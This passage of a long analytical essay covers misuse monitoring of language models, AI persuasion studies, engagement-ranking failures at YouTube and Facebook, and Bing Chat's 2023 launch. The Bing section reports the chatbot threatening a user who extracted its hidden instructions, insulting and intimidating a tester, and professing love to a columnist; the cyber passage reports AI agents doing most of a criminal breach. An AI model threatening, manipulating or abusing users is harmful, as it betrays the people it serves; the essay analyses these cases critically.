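Finding no misuse is evidence that there was none, to the extent that misuse would have been detected. Suppose a builder thinks there is a 30% chance that amateurs are running a large campaign with its model, and an 80% chance that its monitors would notice one. If they notice nothing, the estimate should fall to about 8%. If the builder also starts at 30% for a campaign by a state agency, but its monitors would have only a 10% chance of noticing it, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. Solaiman and colleagues were right to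 treat their own evidence in roughly this way.

Influence operations also have to reach an audience, so they are harder to hide than a private attempt to write malware. A campaign that changed millions of minds would probably leave traces on social media and in opinion polls, even if nobody knew that a language model had written the posts. The lack of such traces is decent evidence against a very large effect, but much weaker evidence against small effects or frequent attempts.

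### Does the lower estimate still hold?

People certainly do try to use language models for propaganda now. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on operations they have disrupted, and they rate each influence campaign on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to Category Six. These are some of the 2026 cases, from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

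| Operation | Use of the model | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of accounts, probably in China | Short comments and images about US data centres, technology and tariffs | One | OpenAI |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two | Anthropic |
| Turkish technology company | Voter targeting and about 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysia | Two | Anthropic |
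| Fake think tank promoted from Russia | Social media posts advertising its website | Low Three | OpenAI |
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff management | Four | Anthropic |

The French agency did almost exactly what OpenAI had feared in 2019. It produced fake news in about 20 languages and adjusted the politics to suit the audience, yet most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement. It had become easier to write the articles but not to find readers for them. The operations with the widest genuine reach used state media outlets, which already had listeners.

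The Chinese groups often requested short comments in bulk, which fits OpenAI's 2022 guess about short content, at least as a description of what propagandists want from a model. The fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", did need long articles, but 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copied from work published elsewhere. Long persuasive text was already fairly easy to find for anyone willing to plagiarize it.

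Anthropic chose notable and novel cases for these reports, so they are not a random sample. It often banned the operators before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. It also cannot follow an operation once the content leaves its platform. OpenAI has observed that China's covert online operations emphasise models that operators run on their own computers. No AI company can monitor that use, which was also the problem with GPT-2, but the models are now much better.

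Experiments avoid the detection problem by measuring persuasion directly, and they have made the danger look both larger and smaller. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

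The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. This slightly supports OpenAI's old length limits, which may have made GPT-3 less persuasive even though they barely reduced violations. But the researchers also slowed the AI down, so shorter replies may not explain all of its drop in persuasiveness.

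Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point,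 compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. This seems right for most outsiders who want to spread propaganda, since they must first get strangers to talk to them. It is less reassuring about the companies that run chatbots, because their users already talk to the chatbots. A 1-point shift, if it held across a hundred million users, would amount to a million people.

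Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power researchers measure has not carried over to the real world. That is too confident, since a shift of a point or two would be very hard to detect in an election result. Simon (2026) claims more cautiously in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning the ability into real influence may be harder. On present evidence, OpenAI was right to lower its estimate of the damage machine-written propaganda would do, though attempts at it are now common.

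Fraud and hacking have gone differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable job scam from Cambodia and deceptive employment schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investment scam that often targeted American doctors and other medical workers in their forties by replying to their posts about golf. Like the spam for medical products, these schemes can make money from a few victims, without influencing a whole electorate.

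In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues were reassured that the people discussing misuse lacked the skill to carry it out. That reasoning no longer works for hacking. In its 2026 report, Anthropic described a political hacker with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator. Each had attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones.

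Before 2022, OpenAI had already listed malware among the abuses it anticipated, so that fear was early rather than mistaken. The monitors in 2019 were probably also right about the amateurs they observed, but only because GPT-2 could not supply the skills those people lacked.

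## Ranking by engagement: YouTube and Facebook

Unlike the people who attacked Tay, most YouTube viewers and Facebook users weren't trying to make the system fail. They clicked, watched and commented, and the companies used those actions to decide what to show next. Each company picked a metric to maximise, raised it, and then found that some of what came with the increase was harmful.

### How a recommender chooses

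In outline, a recommender fills a page like this:

1. It gathers candidates, such as posts from a user's friends and groups, or videos that people with similar habits have watched.
2. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to click, like, comment or share, or how long they will watch.
3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that the builder has chosen, and adds up the results.
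4. It puts the candidates with the highest totals at the top, records what the user does, and learns from that next time.

The score is *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, where each *p* is the predicted chance of an action and each *w* is its weight. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 30, a 2% chance of a comment adds as much to the score as a 60% chance of a like. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, the page can still be bad, because somebody chose the weights based on their opinion of what is good for the user.

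A site can rank posts and videos only by things it can count, such as watch time and comments. These are *proxy metrics*, measurable quantities that stand in for a goal that is hard to measure, such as whether users spent their evening well. OpenAI later ran into a similar problem when it trained a model on users' approval.

A flawed proxy can work quite well for a while. Suppose the time people spend on a video depends equally on two unrelated things, how much it is worth to them and how hard it is to stop watching. The video with the longest watch time out of a thousand will then usually be well above average on both. But people who make videos for a living will do whatever raises their ranking most easily. If adding a cliffhanger every two minutes is easier than doing better research, they will add cliffhangers, and watch time will go up while the videos get no better. *Social Drivers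 and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes the general form of this loop, in which people want attention and so repeat whatever the ranking rewards.

### YouTube: from views to watch time

YouTube originally designed its recommendations to get views and counted every click as a success, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In a 2021 account of how the system developed, YouTube gives the example of someone looking for Wimbledon highlights who keeps clicking on videos that turn out to show fans talking in their bedrooms.

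YouTube therefore changed its suggested videos in March 2012 to favour those that kept people watching, and extended this to search later that year. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the change. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), it explained that people watching more was a sign that "they're happier with the content they've found". It also wanted some of the time households spent watching television, and pointed out that more watching meant more revenue for its partners.

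For tennis highlights the belief was probably right, and it was certainly better than the one it replaced. YouTube also knew that video makers would react. In the same post it advised them not to make videos shorter or longer to rank higher, since it was optimising the length of the whole viewing session. This advice was a weak safeguard because it asked people to ignore an incentive.

By 2021 YouTube had given up the simple version of this belief, writing that "not all watchtime is equal". It now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts everyone else's ratings, and the company checks the predictions against survey answers held out of the training data. This brings the metric closer to what viewers want, but it doesn't address YouTube's own example of a viewer who is delighted with a video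 claiming that the earth is flat. Someone other than the viewer has to watch the video to find that problem.

### Guillaume Chaslot's reversal

Guillaume Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2010 and 2011, and one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. In *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (2019), he wrote that this had "seemed harmless", and that the consequences were unintended but "not unpredictable".

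Chaslot gave the broadcaster KQED a different account. He said he noticed, while still at YouTube, that the algorithms he was working on were promoting flat-earth and anti-vaccine videos. He told his manager that he wanted to build something to get people out of filter bubbles, and the manager said it wasn't a good idea. Chaslot worked on it anyway, and says YouTube fired him shortly afterwards.

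Both versions can be true if he started out untroubled and became worried within a year or so. YouTube would then have had evidence before it announced the move to watch time. But this depends on one former employee's account, given years later when he was a well-known critic of the company. The dates also fit poorly with the usual account, in which watch time caused the trouble. If flat-earth videos were already doing well in 2011, either ranking by clicks was enough to promote them, or engineers were working towards watch time well before the official switch.

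After leaving, Chaslot tried to measure the problem from outside. According to The Markup (2022), he published an analysis in late 2016 in which more than 80% of the videos recommended around the US election favoured Donald Trump, whether the search started from "Trump" or "Clinton". The Markup traces years of similar analyses back to this one. He then built AlgoTransparency, a website that tracks which videos YouTube recommends from the most channels. According to TNW's *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019), Google said it could not reproduce his results, and Chaslot answered that the company could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends.

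Google had a point about the method, because the number of places where a recommendation appears is a poor guide to how many people follow it. In 2019 the tool singled out a video about the Mueller report from RT, a Russian state outlet, because recommendations on so many channels led to it, but the video had relatively few views. Chaslot also had a point, because only YouTube had the better data and it wasn't sharing them.

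Other outsiders had complained before the company acted. CJR reported in 2018 that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food and says it is only giving customers what they want.

### The 2019 decision on borderline content

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that nearly broke its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, flat-earth claims and blatantly false accounts of 9/11. It left the videos on the site, where people could still find them through search or subscriptions. Human evaluators judged a sample, and YouTube trained its systems to imitate their judgments. It began with a small set of videos in the United States and said the change would affect less than 1% of its content.

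By December, YouTube had made more than 30 such changes. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) reported that US watch time of this material from recommendations for channels a viewer doesn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. It compared four weeks in September and October with the time in January when YouTube first took action.

This figure comes from YouTube, which also decided what counted as borderline. If it used the same classifier to demote the videos and to count them, the result would leave out any that the classifier missed. There was also no comparison group. Still, YouTube had just made 30 changes designed to reduce this viewing, and it is hard to explain such a large fall in any other way. The remaining harm is harder to estimate. Chaslot put viewing from recommendations at 700 million hours a day. If even half of one percent of that was borderline,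 it would be 3.5 million hours a day.

Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers for the Mozilla Foundation flagged 3,362 videos that they regretted watching. In its *YouTube Regrets Report*, Mozilla blamed the algorithm because 71% of the reports were about videos that YouTube had recommended. But ADL cites YouTube's own estimate that recommendations drove about 70% of all watch time in 2018. If so, 71% is roughly what one would expect if recommended videos were no more regrettable than any others. The 71% therefore doesn't show that the algorithm was at fault, though the comparison can't rule that out, because one percentage measures reports and the other measures hours.

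YouTube also denies ever having a reason to promote borderline videos. It says it has seen no evidence that they are more engaging on average, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style material. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had said that borderline content on his own site was more engaging. Both could be right about their own users. But an average over all viewers is the wrong measure for a system that makes a different choice for each one. YouTube says surveys show that borderline videos satisfy only a very small portion of its viewers, but recommenders are designed to find the small portion of viewers who will like a given video.

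Better prediction also hides the problem. ArtsJournal's *Why YouTube's Feedback Loop Is So Toxic* quotes Chaslot's argument that as the system improves, it stops recommending such videos to the people who would dislike them and are most likely to report them. A builder that relies on complaints will then receive fewer of them, and may wrongly conclude that the problem is shrinking.

YouTube could have learned much of this in 2012 by paying people to watch a few thousand recommended videos and note which were false. This would have needed no new technology. YouTube also had a reason to look, because in 2011 it had built classifiers to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations. But it seems not to have recognized that a video could be a failure even if it broke no rules and viewers watched it to the end.

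### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

By late 2017 Facebook was worried that its users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and posting less about their own lives. In January 2018 it changed its News Feed, the main scroll of posts, to favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg said that interacting with other people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site.

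*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, uses internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal to describe another motive, to stop the decline in engagement. The motives are compatible, because a team could sincerely think that comments from friends were good for both people and the company.

Facebook put the score together in little more than a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported for CNN that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more people would then post. The resulting points included these:

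| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

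Suppose a post about a new baby gets 300 likes and 10 plain reshares, for a score of 300 + 50 = 350. A post about a local politician gets 40 likes but starts an argument with 60 heated comments. It scores 40 + 1,800 = 1,840, more than five times as much, because a five-word comment earned 30 points whether it was an insult or congratulations. If all the interactions on the politician post came from strangers, and all those on the baby post came from friends and counted in full, the politician post would still score higher, by 552 to 350.

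The survey could not have revealed this, because Facebook had asked people which interactions they valued as participants, and most people do value a comment from a friend. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out that the internal document did not mention asking what was in the posts or comments. The weights also did not account for everyone else who would be shown the argument.

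### What Facebook learned after launch

Tests in August 2018 suggested that the change had slowed the fall in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using Facebook daily. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, as Zuckerberg had hoped. But in repeated surveys by the company's data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

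That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and self-care articles were doing poorly. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked in November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers.

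In April 2019 two Facebook researchers wrote up what European political parties had been telling the company. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the change of algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

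The Polish figure deserves some caution because it is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and it is easier for a party to blame Facebook than to admit that it prefers negative campaigning. Facebook had all the posts and could have checked the estimate by counting them. But parties in several countries gave the same explanation, which they are unlikely to have all invented, and the November analysis of publishers also supports it.

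Facebook's staff also had older warnings about its recommendations. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 presentation in which a company researcher traced 64% of all joins to extremist groups to Facebook's own suggestions. As with Mozilla's figure, a baseline would help, in this case the percentage for ordinary groups. In 2017 another team found that hyperactive accounts, which engagement-based ranking favours, were far more partisan than normal users. Someone who reacts to 1,500 posts gives the ranking system a hundred times as many signals as someone who reacts to 15. So before the 2018 change, people at the company knew that engagement was an unrepresentative measure of what users wanted, but not how parties and publishers would respond to the new weights.

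Facebook's data scientists eventually singled out a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests indicated that reducing this component for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

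Facebook adopted the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric in 2018 to encourage healthier interactions. Two years later, a fix for unhealthy interactions had to avoid lowering MSI, so the metric no longer served its purpose. This often happens with proxy metrics, because teams have targets for the metric but not for the goal.

Facebook kept adjusting the score. It had already cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would soon be worth nothing. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. This clearly revised the 2018 belief, more than three years after the first user surveys. *Changes to the Facebook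 Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) records that news in general also became less prominent.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied to the Journal's story: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No". He added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but he was answering a broader claim than the one in the memos, which described "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content". A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had always used likes, comments and shares. She also said that Facebook had run three tests of it on a subset of users before launch.

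### Why the A/B tests missed it

Even if those three tests were flawless, they could have missed what happened in Poland. In an A/B test, users with the new ranking and users with the old one read posts by the same authors. If the authors change how they write, both groups see the change, so it doesn't show up as a difference between them.

Suppose half of what parties post is negative and a full launch would raise that share to 80%, as the Polish team reported. Suppose also that the new ranking by itself adds 2 percentage points to the share of negative posts in a person's feed. Facebook tests it on 1% of users. The parties have hardly any reason to react, but suppose they move 1% of the way to 80%, which raises the negative share of their posts by 0.3 percentage points.

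| | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 1% of users | 50.3% | 52.3% | 2 points |
| Test on half of users | 65% | 67% | 2 points |
| Before and after full launch | 50% | 82% | 32 points |

More generally, let *d* be the direct effect of the new ranking on one person's feed, *a* the effect of authors' adaptation once everybody has the new ranking, and *s* the share of users in the test who have it. Those users see a change of *d* + *sa* and the others see *sa*, so the test measures a difference of *d*, whatever *s* is. Launching the ranking to everybody produces *d* + *a*. Statisticians call this problem *interference*, because the treatment of some people affects the outcome for others.

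A bigger test doesn't solve this, as the second row shows, and neither does a longer one. Keeping a few users on the old ranking after launch doesn't help either, because they read the same angrier posts as everyone else. The real situation may be worse than the one in the table, since no party would rewrite its posts for 1% of its audience. A small test would then contain no sign of the adaptation, even in the old-ranking group.

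Changing the ranking for a whole audience that reads the same authors would help. Polish parties write for Poles, so Facebook could have launched the change in Poland alone, waited several months, and compared parties' posts there with those in similar countries. But each country would count as a single observation, and an election or a scandal could hide the effect. For example, insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, and it is unclear how much of that had to do with Facebook. Still, a shift from 50% to 80% is so large that even a crude comparison of a few countries would probably have revealed it.

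Facebook began treating countries differently soon after it launched its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) ranking. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September it had chosen 11 countries to receive a mix of MSI and more video in order to protect usage figures. It could have used the same arrangement to learn how the ranking was affecting political posts.

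Facebook could therefore have obtained evidence of how the parties would adapt, but only by waiting several months, and it had given itself about five weeks to design the score. The drop in feed quality would have been much easier to find because it did not depend on authors adapting. Facebook could have asked the people in its three tests whether their feeds had improved.

### Did the ranking make people more hostile?

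Facebook's researchers believed the new ranking rewarded hostile posts and changed what people wrote. Many outside critics went further and argued that such ranking makes users hate the other side. Political scientists call that hatred *affective polarisation*, and usually measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

The largest early tests took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, then called Facebook, on experiments with consenting users. UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) reported that the algorithms strongly influenced what people saw, but that changing them did not change people's political attitudes. In one experiment, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), some users saw the newest posts first.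 Those users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

Critics soon found a problem with the comparison. After the election, Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* showed that these measures reduced the misinformation reaching the control group, who had the ordinary feed. The experiment had therefore partly compared a newest-first feed with an algorithm temporarily changed to limit misinformation. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of Science, said the experiment's paper needed no correction but readers should know about the concern. Meta said it had been open with the researchers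 about what it was doing.

The 2020 experiment would have had a deeper limitation even in a quiet year. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the experiment doesn't capture any effect ranking has on what people choose to post. The same interference undermined Facebook's own tests. Moving some users to a newest-first feed can't show what politicians would write if everyone had one. The 2020 results are therefore good evidence against a large direct effect on readers over a few months, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the Polish party was right.

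Switching off an algorithm may also fail to undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. Users who switched from a newest-first feed to the algorithm shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Users who switched the other way did not shift back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation, which agrees with Meta's result. Only about a quarter of participants initially used the newest-first feed, and people who avoid the default may react differently from other users.

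Experiments that changed which kinds of posts people saw have had more success. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After a week with those posts pushed far down, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of these posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals only just exclude zero, but the effects are opposite and about the same size, which is reassuring.

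This shows that a feed can make people slightly more hostile. It is weaker evidence against engagement ranking, because the hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. But political posts overall drew more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement would probably show people more political posts, both hostile and moderate.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried something similar for much longer. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some of the alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The study's broader index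 fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. The researchers found no effect on well-being or on knowledge of the news. Active time fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, which suggests that Facebook's managers may have overestimated how much engagement they would lose with a calmer feed.

Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because creators would then have a reason to write differently, the reverse of what happened in Poland. That expectation is sensible, but nobody has tested it, and an outside researcher can't test it with a browser extension.

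The best recent evidence on YouTube is reassuring about most people. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three, participants chose what to watch from recommendations that were either evenly balanced or tilted three to one towards the side of the video they had just seen. The topics were gun control and the minimum wage. In the fourth, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The recommendations changed what people watched but did not detectably polarise their opinions.

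Each session lasted half an hour at most, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out slower effects, or effects on a few vulnerable people. They also note that YouTube's system before 2019 may have been worse. If one viewer in 1,000 were susceptible, their experiments would have included about nine such people, far too few to show up in an average. At the same rate, about two million of the 2.1 billion people who log in to YouTube each month would be susceptible.

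So the evidence does not support the fear that YouTube was radicalising its audience on a large scale. But YouTube's 2019 decision did not depend on that fear. A recommendation for a phony cancer cure can seriously harm someone who believes it without changing their politics.

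## Long conversations: Bing Chat

A few questions may not be enough to reveal what a chatbot does, just as half an hour of videos may not be enough to reveal what a recommender does to people. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, it handled most brief exchanges well but insulted or threatened some people who kept talking to it. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each made up of one user message and one reply.

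Microsoft's chief technology officer said that nobody could have discovered this behaviour in a lab. A user in India had complained about it on Microsoft's forum eleven weeks before the launch.

### Why a chatbot can fail late

Before each reply, the software gives the language model the builder's hidden instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any web pages it has looked up. The model bases its reply on all of this text, so its fortieth reply depends on 39 earlier exchanges that no tester wrote.

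Models learn from human writing, in which quarrels usually continue once they start, so one irritable reply makes another more likely. Chatbots also tend to match the user's tone, so an annoyed user gets a sharper answer and becomes more annoyed.

The builder's instructions become a smaller part of the text as a conversation grows. If they take up 1,000 words and each turn adds 250, they make up 80% of the text after one turn and about 7% after fifty. This share doesn't measure the instructions' influence, but in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of chatbots instructions, had them talk to each other, and found that they followed the instructions noticeably less within eight rounds.

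Even without any of this, a longer conversation has more chances to go wrong. If the chance of failure at each turn is *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5%, that comes to about 2.5% over 5 turns and 22% over 50. Here is the same sum for three invented chatbots:

| Chance of failure at each turn | Over 5 turns | Over 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% |
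| 0.5% at first, rising by 0.1 points each turn | 3.5% | 78% |
| 5% for one user in ten, zero for everyone else | 2.3% | 9% |

If testers held 200 five-turn conversations with each chatbot, they should expect four to seven failures from each, and chance could easily change the chatbots' ranking. Testers can hardly tell them apart with short tests, even though one fails more than eight times as often as another over fifty turns.

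### The first ten days

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and gave access to people from a waiting list. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model that turned out to be an early version of GPT-4. It sometimes called itself Sydney, a codename from its development.

Some of the trouble began with ordinary questions. Fortune (2023) described a screenshot in which someone asked when the latest *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022. That date had passed two months earlier, but the chatbot then insisted that it was still 2022. Other users tried to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such exchanges, quotes the chatbot's reply to a man who had tweeted about doing this: "I can do a lot of things if you provoke me." The chatbot then mentioned exposing his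 personal information and ruining his chances of getting a job.

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, wrote that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He took this back a week later in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), after a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a report on the first week, was mostly positive and said that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. In sessions of 15 or more questions, however, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft thought most people would never see the unintended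 tone, because it took a lot of prompting to produce.

The thumbs-up figure could not have shown much about long conversations. If one conversation in a hundred had gone badly and its user had rated every response in it thumbs-down, the approval rate would have dropped by about one percentage point.

Microsoft also reported that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", a use it said it "didn't fully envision". This is hard to understand, since Microsoft had already launched the social chatbots XiaoIce and Tay. The most likely explanation is that the Bing team thought of its product as a search engine. People usually stop asking a search engine questions once they have an answer, but someone chatting for fun has no particular reason to stop.

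On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing Chat to 5 turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. It said that the vast majority of people found what they wanted within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

That 1% understates the problem. Microsoft defines a turn as a question and a reply, so 50 messages would be about 25 turns if Microsoft counted both as messages. The trouble began at around 15 turns, so more than 1% of conversations probably reached that point. Long conversations also make up a larger share of messages than of conversations. If they averaged 60 messages and the others averaged 6, then 1% of conversations would contain about 9% of messages.

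### How much did length explain?

The cap shows that Microsoft believed the risk of failure grows as a conversation gets longer. If the risk were the same at every turn, fifty questions would be as risky in ten sessions of five as in one long session, and the cap wouldn't help. For the chatbot in the table whose risk rises, splitting fifty turns into ten sessions cuts the chance of a failure from 78% to about 30%. Microsoft imposed the cap even though it made the product worse, and many users called the result useless, so it presumably took its own explanation seriously. It later raised the limit in steps to 30 turns.

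Length was only part of the explanation. In the *Avatar* exchange, the chatbot's first reply was already wrong, and the hostility came from the argument that followed. In at least one other case, the chatbot had searched the web and found the user's own tweet about its hidden instructions, so it was responding to text from outside the conversation. The chatbot's behavior seems to depend on what the text contains, and a long conversation is one way a quarrel can become part of that text.

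ChatGPT is also an awkward comparison for Microsoft, because it had been available for more than two months and people had long conversations with it too, yet it did not become notorious for threatening them. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed to this difference in a post called *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning (the extra training that turns a general language model into an assistant) appeared to be. He also raised the more worrying possibility that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. This is unlikely to be the complete explanation, since later versions of ChatGPT were more capable than Bing's model and much better behaved.

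OpenAI seems to have had a similar concern about training before the launch. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft in early 2023 to slow the Bing integration because the technology needed more training.

Microsoft restricted the topics of conversations as well as their length. When users asked about the chatbot's feelings or about Sydney, it now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation, much as Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo had refused to discuss religion.

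### The complaint from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone using the name Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's support forum titled *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. Willison (2023) used the same title for his post about the thread. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gupta said the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and said, "You are alone and powerless."

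The complaint is almost certainly genuine, although Fortune could not confirm that these replies were real and Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, at first suspected a hoax. A hoaxer in November 2022 would have had to imitate a style of abuse that the public did not see until February, and Microsoft confirmed that it had tested a chatbot called Sydney in India. But the exchange was not a neutral test. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta became more aggressive as it went on and swore at the chatbot, which fits Microsoft's explanation about tone.

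Reports disagree about when the Indian trial began:

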